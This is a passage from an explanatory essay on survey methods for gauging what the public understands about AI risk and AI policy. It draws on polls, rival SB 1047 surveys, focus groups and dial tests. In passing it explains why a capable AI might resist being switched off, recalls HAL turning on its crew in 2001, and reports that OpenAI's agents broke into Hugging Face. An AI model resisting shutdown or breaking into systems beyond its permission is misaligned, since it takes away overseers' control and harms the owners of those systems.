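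However, people do not always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public salience. People who volunteer to forecast AI presumably follow it closely, and they may have assumed that everybody else was starting to do the same.

Even an excellent forecasting record would not show whose extinction estimate to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk. A test question also has to ask about the world rather than about what a panel will say, because predicting a panel's answers takes knowledge of the panel as well as of AI. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress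 had been rapid. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected.

The third row of the table can't be scored for years, but it seems to conflict with the polls on concern. The public gave a much lower chance than experts did of a deadly or very costly AI event. Yet in the spring survey, only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, against 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public's greater general pessimism about AI evidently comes from other concerns, such as jobs or relationships.

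### How knowledge relates to attitude

In Pew's 2022 test, 31% of people who got all six questions right were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of those who got two or fewer right. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and likewise found that people who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science. The relationship varied little between cultures but more between fields, so an average over all of science is weak evidence about AI in particular.

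Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found what looks like the opposite. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. The researchers attribute this to AI seeming more magical to people who don't know how it works. But being willing to use AI is different from believing that it is good for the country. Someone can be happy to let a chatbot plan a holiday and still fear what such systems will become.

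Field's survey of 111 AI experts covered the risk arguments themselves, and experts less familiar with them were less worried. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) fairly well or better, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

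About ten AI safety researchers could produce much of that. They know the terms from their work, and they rated the claim that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics. If we assume their familiarity was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, including them would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowing the term made no difference within either group.

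Familiarity here is also self-rated, and such ratings are easy to misreport. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who said they knew it at least fairly well.

None of these correlations shows that knowledge changes attitudes. People's attitudes may determine what they read, as with nanotechnology, but a third factor, such as education, could also produce the whole pattern. In Pew's test, 53% of people with a postgraduate degree answered every question correctly, against 14% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Suppose that 30% of graduates and 45% of everyone else are more concerned than excited, whatever they know about AI. If graduates make up 70% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers, then 34.5% of high scorers and 42% of low scorers will be concerned, and knowledge will appear to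 reduce concern when it has no effect.

To find the direction of the effect, a researcher has to teach randomly chosen people about AI. Field tried this on a small scale by assigning his experts one of four readings, three of them warnings and one an ordinary technology article. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the warnings and the ordinary article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the study could detect only a large effect. The result is weak evidence against the idea that experts are unconcerned merely because nobody has explained the risks to them. It provides almost no evidence about the effects of a longer course of study.

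### Questions about the risk arguments

The tests described here cover where people meet AI, what chatbots do and how chatbots learn. Almost none include questions about the arguments for or against catastrophic risk. Dana could get full marks on all of them and still believe scientists got the 10% figure by testing chatbots.

Such questions are not especially hard to write. Here is one possible version for loss of control:

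Why do some researchers think a very capable AI system might resist being switched off?

- It would be afraid of dying.
- It could pursue almost any goal better if it kept running.
- Its makers would program it to protect itself.
- It would come to hate the people in charge of it.
- Not sure.

The second answer is correct and should remain correct after today's models are obsolete. The other answers draw on science fiction and on the belief that AI does only what its programmers tell it to. A companion question could cover the main objection.

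Multiple choice would still overstate understanding, because a careful reader might work out the answer from the options. Before using the question in a national survey, a researcher should test it on people who can explain the argument unaided and on people who can't. If both groups choose the second answer equally often, the question does not measure understanding.

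## Survey methods for testing whether people understand a proposed rule

Someone who can explain why a capable AI system might resist being switched off may not know what a law about switching it off would require. American pollsters have found large majorities in favor of mandatory safety tests, incident reporting (companies telling the government when something goes wrong) and off switches, but they rarely check what people think these measures involve.

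The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. The Institute, which advocates AI regulation, asked whether respondents agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Among them, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and the rest were not sure.

The question leaves out nearly everything a law would contain, such as who would hold the switch and who could order its use, even though answering it seems to take only ordinary English. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the question "did not specify a mechanism" and describes three that researchers discuss: governments could control access to the specialised chips that frontier AI needs, a company could cut off its customers' access to a model, or someone could cut the power to a data centre. Laws based on these mechanisms would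 be very different. For example, cutting off customers does nothing about a stolen copy of the model running somewhere else.

The word "guaranteed" makes the question even harder. Researchers treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem, so a law that required a literal guarantee might forbid the most powerful systems until someone solved it. Most respondents probably didn't read the question that way, because only 21% in the same survey preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to mandatory safety standards.

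### Opinions made up on the spot

Some of the 86% may have had no view on off switches before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes, based on a survey that questioned the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the long debate that followed.

People's answers to the same policy question two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5. Real changes of mind could not easily explain this. The overall percentages barely moved, so changes in opposite directions would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart were also typically as consistent as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind would usually make them less consistent.

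Converse proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else picks at random. In the simplest version, with two equally popular answers, half of the people who pick at random will land on the other side next time. If r is their share of the sample, then

share who switch sides = r/2

correlation between the two waves = 1 − r

A correlation of 0.4 would mean that 60% of people were picking at random. In the extreme case, researchers put the share as high as 80%. Critics such as Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson blamed the questions instead, because a person with a stable view may still answer a vague question differently on different days. Smith thinks there may be a continuum from no attitude, through weak and changeable attitudes, to firm ones.

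Taken literally, the simple model implies that 45% of the Annenberg panel guessed on local data centres, where the correlation was 0.55, and 36% guessed on AI's expected impact on the country, where it was 0.64. These estimates are surely too high, because the questions had more than two answers and some people must have changed their minds. Still, asking the same people about an off switch twice would show how many of the 86% give the same answer again.

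Questions about laws that don't exist catch non-attitudes more directly. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a Public Affairs Act that they had made up, and 33% of a Cincinnati-area sample took a side. HuffPost describes one of their experiments in which the share fell from 24% to 4% when people could answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue. In 2013, HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online with an "unsure" option, and 15% gave an opinion. In a British version, 18% did, as Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

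People who make up answers may still base them on cues in the question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but very obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% of people offered opinions. Many apparently supported one of them, the Monetary Control Act, because they thought it was meant to fight inflation, when it actually dealt with bank regulation. Party cues can also produce instant opinions. When HuffPost told respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal a fictitious act, 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats.

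Following the news may not help much. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of Britons gave opinions on policy issues that didn't exist, and that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to do so.

A pollster could ask about an invented AI law to see how many people take sides on it. Subtracting that share from the 86% would be wrong, though, because people who have never heard of any bill can still attach some meaning to "off switch" but almost none to "Public Affairs Act."

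### Checking what people think a rule says

To test comprehension, a pollster needs a rule definite enough for people to misunderstand. Suppose a bill says that any company spending more than $100 million on training an AI model must have an outside auditor test it before release, and must report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. (A bill could also draw the line by the amount of computing used in training, which specialists call a compute threshold.)

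The cheapest method is a multiple-choice question, such as "Who would carry out the test?" It identifies people who skimmed the description or assumed that the government does the testing. But a respondent who still remembers the description can answer correctly by matching words, as in the factual quizzes about AI. The answer options can also suggest a meaning. When HuffPost asked respondents what the Public Affairs Act was about, 17% chose one of three invented descriptions, such as an attempt to reduce lavish fundraisers.

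Asking people to restate the rule in their own words removes these hints and can expose gaps that opinion questions hide. In a 1950s study that Smith describes, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question still had an opinion on the issue. However, the answers take time to grade, and at least two people should grade each one without knowing whether the respondent supports the rule. Fluent writers will also tend to score better than people who understand the rule equally well but write little.

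In scenario items, respondents decide whether the rule would apply in a particular case. A survey might include one item on whether a start-up that spent $2 million on training would have to hire an auditor, and another on whether a company that spent $300 million on a model but never released it would have to. These questions test whether people can work out what follows from a rule, which is closer to comprehension as defined here than remembering its text. The rule should cover about half of the cases, just as about half of the statements in a true-false quiz should be true. If it covers two cases out of four, someone guessing would get all four right only one time in 16. Scenarios work badly when the rule is unclear, because even lawyers may disagree about the answer.

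Unlike these methods, an attention check tests only whether people are reading, for example by telling them to tick "agree". Dana could pass every attention check and still think that the government would audit her school's chatbot. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed such checks. That may reduce the effect of some careless answers, although the title of Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) suggests that the problem is hard to solve.

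### How a check changes the headline

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people read about the audit rule, 800 (80%) support it, and 350 pass a comprehension check. Support is 70% among those who pass (245 people) and 85% among the 650 who fail (555 people).

The 70% may be too high, because some people would have passed by luck if the check was a single question with four options and no "not sure". After correction for guessing, about 133 of the 350 people who passed understood the rule, and the other 217 guessed right. If the lucky guessers supported the rule at the same rate as the people who failed, they account for about 185 of the 245 supporters who passed. That leaves 60 supporters among the 133 who understood, or 45%, so researchers who relied on this one question could miss that most people who understood the rule did not support it.

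Suppose nobody guessed, so the 70% is right. Education could still produce the whole gap, as it could with knowledge and concern about AI, so the gap doesn't show that understanding the rule makes people less favourable.

| | Supporters among those who passed | Supporters among those who failed | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 graduates | 182 of 280 | 78 of 120 | 65% |
| 600 non-graduates | 63 of 70 | 477 of 530 | 90% |
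| All 1,000 | 245 of 350 | 555 of 650 | 80% |

Suppose 65% of graduates and 90% of everyone else support a rule, whether or not they pass a comprehension check. Understanding makes no difference to support in either group. Support is lower among people who pass only because most of them are graduates. Education can also push the other way. In a 2025 survey on testing AI programs before use, 93% of people with a postgraduate degree favoured mandatory tests, compared with 75% of those with no more than a high school education. If that survey had included a comprehension check, understanding might have looked like a cause of support.

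Adjusting for education would still leave other differences, such as interest in politics or trust in government. The better solution is to assign people at random, so that half the sample reads a clear explanation of how the audit rule would work and the other half reads something equally long on another subject. The researcher then compares everyone in one half with everyone in the other. Comparing only the people who passed would bring the problem back, because the explanation changes who passes.

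If the explanation raises the pass rate from 35% to 60% and lowers support from 80% to 76%, then

effect of understanding = change in support / change in share who understand = −4/25 = −0.16

Understanding the rule would therefore lower support by 16 percentage points among the people who understood it because of the explanation. This estimate assumes that the explanation affects support only by improving understanding, which would be false if the explanation were slanted. The method also requires a large sample. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 2.6 points, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. A researcher would need about 1,700 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point difference.

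### Asking people to explain how a rule works

Researchers can ask people to explain how a proposed rule would work. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that used this method with 198 Americans and six policies, including a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People rated how well they understood each policy on a seven-point scale. They then explained how two of the policies would work and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

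Their opinions also seemed to become more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale of support, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. To rule out the possibility that people felt obliged to back down after a poor explanation, the researchers asked another 111 people for their position only after explaining, and their average extremity was 1.19.

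In a second experiment, some people listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy instead of explaining how it worked. Listing reasons lowered their ratings of their own understanding less than explaining did. This makes sense, because "I trust scientists" is a reason to support cap and trade but doesn't explain how a cap reduces emissions.

The moderating effect has not replicated. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, compared with 112 in the original analysis. People again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, also lists a 2023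 replication by Walker and colleagues, which found more extreme positions among people who had articulated their understanding. Explaining a policy may moderate people's positions only on issues they judge by consequences, not on those that touch their deepest values. If so, it might still work for audit rules, but it isn't safe to assume that it does.

The fall in rated understanding seems more reliable, and it is useful for AI polls. If someone says she understands outside audits but then can't say what an auditor would look at, both she and the pollster learn that she understood less than she thought. But the rating measures confidence. Someone whose rating doesn't fall may have been satisfied with a wrong explanation, so somebody still has to grade what she wrote.

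### Arguments and costs

Pollsters can also show people arguments against a rule before asking whether they support it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did this more thoroughly than most in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It briefed 1,202 adults on AI and on a proposal to test AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example on loans or medical coverage. The respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it.

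Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing argument. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal. The most convincing objection, at 69%, was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. At least 48% of the sample must therefore have found that objection convincing and still favoured the proposal.

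That could reflect a considered judgment that the benefits outweigh a real danger, or it could come from people who will call almost any well-written paragraph convincing. The survey had no comparison group without the briefing, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Respondents also rated how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 70% gave it 6 or more, so at least 9% favoured a rule that they rated no better than tolerable.

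The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints the wording of the June survey, which included objections in some questions but not in others. The off-switch question had none. Questions that asked people to support or oppose a policy gave arguments on both sides, and they drew lower support, from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for mandatory safety tests. The policies differ, so the objections may not explain the whole gap.

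The Institute's report says that its forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection, but the published wording of some choices doesn't clearly do this. People chose "regulatory guardrails" over no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the description of guardrails mentions no drawback, so respondents had little to weigh against the protection.

Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. When the only alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents wanted to keep new data centres out of their community, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Someone may prefer regulated data centres to none, and none to unregulated ones, so the difference needn't mean that people were confused. Reporting either figure without the alternative would be misleading.

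Measured support is again lower when people choose policies from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey from the same month that asked people to tick every AI policy they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax on AI to pay for a dividend, was chosen by 39.9%. People may leave policies unticked that they would support if asked about each one, so this figure is compatible with the higher ones, but it suggests that many supporters would not bring the idea up themselves.

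None of these polls specified how large a rule's drawbacks would be. A pollster could tell one random third of a sample that audits would delay new models by a month, tell another third that they would delay them by a year, and not mention a delay to the rest. If support is the same in all three groups, respondents may think the audits are worth the delay, or they may not have noticed or understood the information about it. A follow-up question about the length of the delay would help distinguish between these explanations. The answers would still be hypothetical, because respondents would not experience the delay.

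In a conjoint experiment, each person sees two versions of a rule and picks one. The researcher randomly varies many features at once, including who does the testing, which companies the rule covers, what the penalty is and how much the rule costs, then estimates how much each feature changes people's choices. Having to choose makes it harder for people to approve of everything. The results can also show whether people notice details that ought to matter, such as whether the company or an outsider does the testing.

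Researchers can easily misread the results, because people who care strongly about a feature count for more than people who care a little. Suppose 40% of people always choose the version with an off switch. The other 60% would slightly rather not have one, but they care more about price, so they pick the cheaper version and consider the switch only when the prices are equal. If each version is randomly priced low or high, the one with the switch will be cheaper a quarter of the time, and this group will choose it only then. Overall, people choose the switch in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of the pairs where only one version has it. Researchers could then report that the public prefers rules with off switches, although 60% of people would rather not have one.

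### When opposing sponsors poll on the same bill

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Before the governor vetoed it in September, supporters and opponents both commissioned polls to show that the public was on their side.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a survey of 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The question described how "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and it gave no argument for the bill. The preceding question included the claim that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California.

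The American Prospect pointed out that the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training. The Chamber replied that its question came directly from language in the bill. If the survey had included a scenario item about a small start-up, many respondents would have answered it wrong, but they would have been repeating what the pollster had told them.

The memo also claims that voters "express great concern" that SB 1047 may hamper innovation, but none of its five published questions asked about that. At most, the pollster raised a similar concern in the text of the question on the bill.

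The AI Policy Institute, on the other side, asked in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. It gave arguments for and against, and 59% of respondents were in favour. Its *Poll* put support at 65% in August. Two organisations that co-sponsored the bill got the highest figures. One of them commissioned a national poll that found 80% support, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

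| Who commissioned or designed the poll | When in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | May | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute | July | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | Early August | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute | Late August | 70% | – |
| AI Policy Institute with a critic of the bill | 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |
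| Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor (national sample) | September | 80% | – |

The September poll of Californians is the most informative. The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. Its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, respondents favoured the supporters by 54% to 28%. When told which well-known people and organisations were on each side, they favoured the supporters by only 48% to 33%. The lead shrank from 37 points to 15 within one survey. The results suggest that Californians leaned towards the bill when they heard a balanced description, but that many held this view weakly.

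The table shows the combined effect of sponsors' choices of wording, question order and sample, not the effect of a sponsor's name. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to randomly assign people in one sample to answer different sponsors' questions.

Clear pairs of rival polls on a single bill are hard to find in 2026, but two polls on international cooperation come close. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, which 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans favoured. The gap between the parties was about 20 points in the first poll and 6 points in the second. The Institute's question mentioned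 aviation safety and offered no rival policy, which probably made it easier for Republicans to say yes.

Survey answers about export controls show a similar pattern. When the Institute asked about limits on sharing AI technology with "China, Russia, and other adversary nations", 64% were in favour, 16% were against and 19% were not sure. YouGov's *Policy Support*, from 2025, asked more plainly about ending limits on where American AI chips can be sold, and 30% were in favour, 37% against and 34% not sure. A person who knows nothing about chips can still work out an answer when a question mentions adversaries, just as Schuman and Presser's respondents worked out answers about the Monetary Control Act.

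Sponsors can also disagree about what a single result means. Congress has repeatedly considered stopping states from regulating AI. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59% of voters opposed one such proposal, a ten-year ban. In the Institute's June survey, 20% wanted states to set their own rules, 50% wanted them to do so until Congress passes a law, and 16% wanted no state rules. The Institute added the first two figures and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could add the last two and report that 66% want states to stop once Congress acts. It would help to add a scenario item, such as whether a stricter state law should still apply if Congress passed a weak one.

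### Whether voters need to know the mechanism

It may be unreasonable to expect survey respondents to describe a proposed rule in detail. Most people want aircraft inspections but could not describe one. They know what the inspections are for, they have seen or read about crashes, and they leave the details to specialists.

Smith makes this case with the minimum wage. A free-market conservative can oppose raising it without knowing the current rate, because he objects to minimum wages in principle. A person who wants to redistribute income can support an increase without knowing the rate either. Both have real opinions, but both would fail a factual quiz. Similarly, Dana can reasonably hold that nobody should run a machine that nobody can stop, even if she hasn't chosen between controlling chips and cutting the power.

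A respondent doesn't need to expect a catastrophe to understand a proposed rule. Engagious (2026), which tested messages about AI, found that people supported six AI policies, including a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. People can want a precaution against something they don't expect, such as fire exits in a building, so this finding doesn't show that support is unrelated to understanding.

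Smith also recognises a limit to this defence. A staunch conservative might reject an increase in the minimum wage without knowing what the term means, because "increase" sounds like more government, so his answer would only reflect his view of government. Some of the 86% may likewise have been expressing a general wish for safety or a dislike of technology companies, and would have agreed to any reassuring phrase.

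A legislator who cites the 86% in support of a particular bill also assumes that the bill's mechanism serves the goal. Two people who both want an off switch may disagree about whether the government should be able to use it over a company's objections. The survey doesn't show how many respondents would take each side.

A pollster could test whether people who know only a rule's goal judge the rule by whether it would achieve that goal. Half of a sample would read that the government can order a company to switch off a dangerous model. The other half would read that the company alone decides whether the model is dangerous and faces no penalty if it does nothing. People who care about being able to stop an AI system should like the second version much less, even if they know nothing about chips or data centres. If support were about 86% for both, respondents would most likely have reacted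 to the words "off switch" and ignored the details.

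## Focus groups and dial tests

Someone who tells a pollster that she wants an "off switch" for AI could mean several things. The easiest way to find out is to ask follow-up questions. Pollsters can't do that with a thousand people, but moderators and interviewers can do it with a few dozen, and they may hear misunderstandings that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. Most recent focus groups on AI, however, were meant to find messages that people like.

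### How the methods work

A focus group is a moderated discussion among roughly six to twelve people. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) combined five focus groups with a survey of 2,911 UK adults. Stone heads Diffusion, which published the study. He writes that philanthropy funded it and that no funder influenced the findings.

Recruiters choose participants with a screener, a short questionnaire that shows who fits the group. Diffusion had used its survey to sort the public into six "mindsets" based on their views on AI, and it recruited each of four groups from a single mindset. The fifth group was made up of women who were thinking of abandoning the Labour Party. The online edition of Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that 48 people took part in two-hour Zoom sessions in April 2026. Diffusion recruited no group from the Market Optimists, who are keen on AI, or the Disengaged Traditionalists,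 who are mostly over 55 and rarely use it. Those two mindsets make up 40% of UK adults.

The moderator works from a discussion guide, which usually starts with open questions and becomes more specific. Afterwards, someone codes the transcript by giving each relevant passage a label from a list. Stone did this himself and used an AI model as a cross-check. He counted 13 participants who thought institutions could still act on AI, 9 who didn't and 26 who expressed both views.

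Ideally, two people code the same transcripts separately, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa shows how well they agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who assigned Stone's three labels at random, in the proportions he found, would agree on 40% of participants (0.27² + 0.54² + 0.19²). If two human coders agreed on 70%, kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa can't be calculated for this study because it had no second human coder, and Stone rightly calls his classifications interpretive.

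In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider while a message plays, and the researcher can see which phrases raise or lower the average rating. This is a good way to find sentences that put people off, but it doesn't record what people took those sentences to mean.

A cognitive interview is the most direct way to find out how people understand a survey question. Researchers test a draft question on one person at a time, asking them to think aloud as they answer, repeat the question in their own words, and say what particular words meant to them. Suppose Dana agrees that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. When the interviewer asks which systems she was thinking of, she mentions the chatbot on her phone and says she thinks the switch would stop it listening to her. Her "yes" therefore had little to do with frontier AI.

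Participants' analogies and questions are also informative. A person who compares AI to a calculator expects different problems than someone who compares it to a guard dog. Someone who asks who would control the switch has begun to think about how the rule would work.

### What British participants meant by AI

Diffusion's survey asked people to explain AI to a friend who knew little about it. Of the 2,758 codable answers, 24% described AI in terms of brains, bodies or thinking, 22% as a machine or tool, 11% in mythical or science-fiction terms, and 8% as something fake. People aged 55 and over were much more likely to describe it as fake (15%) than those under 25 (4%).

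One respondent defined AI as "Something that looks and sounds real but isn't." That person may have been thinking only of faked pictures and videos, in which case a question about whether AI could escape human control would make little sense to them. A multiple-choice question about concern would not have revealed this.

Diffusion sometimes reads too much into people's words. It counts "a computer system which is fed data by humans" as an animal metaphor, and suggests that people who talk this way may see a regulator as the handler of an animal that could bite. But people have talked about feeding data to computers for decades without picturing an animal, and an interviewer could have settled the matter by asking people what they meant.

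The study also claims that many people are scared because they understand AI, citing a "literacy index" that it presents as a measure of demonstrated understanding. According to its methods section, however, the index averages nine five-point ratings of familiarity and is modeled on earlier scales on which people rated themselves. The finding that some heavy users of AI are very worried and others are not is sound, but it is more about use and confidence than knowledge.

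### What they meant by regulation

In the survey, 85% chose strong laws over trusting companies to innovate responsibly. The focus groups suggest that these people don't all want the same laws. Gary, who reviews cases for a medical regulator, wanted images made with AI to carry a label like the one on a cigarette packet. Margaret, a retiree, wanted the government to bring in experts and give them power to act. Rory, who runs a children's mental health service, thought the power to switch systems off was missing. Deepak, an engineer, objected to the word "audit" and proposed specific tests, public incident reports and the withdrawal of systems after verified harm.

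One of the messages in the study called for a regulator with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. Diffusion acknowledges that the non-experts used none of this vocabulary but concludes that they "were asking for the same thing." That is arguably true of Margaret. Gary's label might help people recognize a deepfake, but it would do nothing about an AI system that broke out of a company's computers. Margaret and Gary would presumably both count among the 85%.

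Participants were dismissive about the risk of losing control of AI. Kirstie called it scaremongering and compared it to the worries about computers failing in the year 2000. Dionne thought the idea of people becoming prisoners of AI was silly. Freya said you could just "pull the plug out and it's gone." Diffusion concludes that warnings about existential risk misjudge the timing of people's concerns, which may be true of Kirstie. But Freya's objection was about whether people can shut AI down, and about a third of the experts in Field's survey agreed with a statement similar to hers. The moderator could have asked her what would happen if copies of the system were running in other countries, to find out whether she had understood the argument she was rejecting.

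### What a dial score measures

All of Diffusion's survey respondents also took a dial test. They heard five messages about AI policy in random order and moved a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. They had to move it at least once every two seconds, even if they had no reaction to record.

The message about keeping advanced AI under human control did worst on the dial. It averaged 53.9 after ten seconds, while the other four were between 61.4 and 62.5, and it finished at 66.1. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise found existential risk the least compelling of their six themes among Americans. But Diffusion's description of it as an argument people "do not engage with" seems too strong, because the message gained 12.2 points between the tenth second and the end, compared with 10.8 for the message about an independent regulator. Its first sentence may explain much of its poor result.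 When people rated the messages again after hearing them in full, the message promising innovation and growth came last.

Low scores are also ambiguous. During the message about a regulator, the listeners Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists gave lower scores than the Market Optimists, and Diffusion took this as a sign of sharper concern about the risks described. During the message about long-term control, Diffusion took their lower scores as a sign of *less* concern. Either reading could be right, because a listener may lower the slider when she dislikes what a message describes or when she doesn't believe it.

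### Engagious's two rounds

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American messaging firm Engagious, summarises dial tests and discussions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious held the first round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. Participants heard one script that favoured AI safety rules and one that was optimistic about AI.

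The safety script proposed six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, and companies would need to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for crises. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres. Participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than the general idea of more regulation, because they distrusted bureaucracy.

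Participants were harder to convince that a catastrophe was plausible. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, which had happened about a month earlier, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

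That result is believable. People have to trust Altman to accept his warning, but a break-in is evidence even to someone who dislikes him. However, Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. Two weeks of news had also passed. To isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, the firm would have had to randomly assign some groups to hear it and others to hear the company leaders' warnings on the same days.

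Readers also can't tell how large the effect was, because the topline doesn't include the number of participants, dial scores or transcripts. Neither the topline nor Engagious's home page identifies who paid for the work. The home page promises customers that they can proceed "knowing that your message will work." A firm in that business rewrites a script until it persuades people, so the August script probably shows what a good advocate can achieve rather than what ordinary news coverage does. The comparison may also have been unfair, since Engagious says the optimistic script contained many weak arguments.

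The best evidence of understanding in the topline comes from participants' objections. Some liberals thought companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men pointed out that American rules would not bind China, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. These participants were working out what would happen if a rule became law, which someone can turn a dial up to 90 without doing.

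### Film references

After hearing about Hugging Face, participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests its script may have prompted this by mentioning Hollywood. Some people make the connection unprompted, though. One of Diffusion's respondents, explaining AI to an imagined friend, said, "You're playing with fire. Terminator."

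Some of these films are better teaching aids than others. In *2001*, the spaceship's computer believes the mission depends on it, so it turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it. Anyone who remembers that scene has a fair idea of why a system with a goal might resist being switched off. In *Maximum Overdrive*, lorries and lawnmowers start killing people after the Earth passes through a comet's tail, which has no bearing on AI.

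When a participant names a film, it shows only that they found the story familiar. A moderator can learn more by asking how the film resembles the real event and how it differs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to solve a problem, which required neither consciousness nor hatred of people. A participant who explains that the AI "woke up" is describing the film's plot instead of the event. But participants can also use the film to understand the event, for example by saying that the agents behaved like the computer in *2001* but were not trying to hurt anyone.

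### Technical terms

No published focus group on AI risk seems to have asked people what "frontier AI", "superintelligence" or "alignment" means to them. "Frontier" might suggest border control or space travel, and "alignment" car wheels or party politics. These are guesses that a dozen cognitive interviews would be enough to check.

Even the term "artificial intelligence" can be hard to define. The research firm Sago (2023) reported that all 14 swing voters in a Pennsylvania group knew the term, but many struggled to define it. In August 2025, Sago reported on 11 swing voters in Georgia, ten of whom had used AI. Their fears included that AI "destroys humanity" or becomes "overly sentient". Sago doesn't report how the second group defined AI, so it is impossible to tell whether two years of news and chatbots had made the term clearer to such voters.

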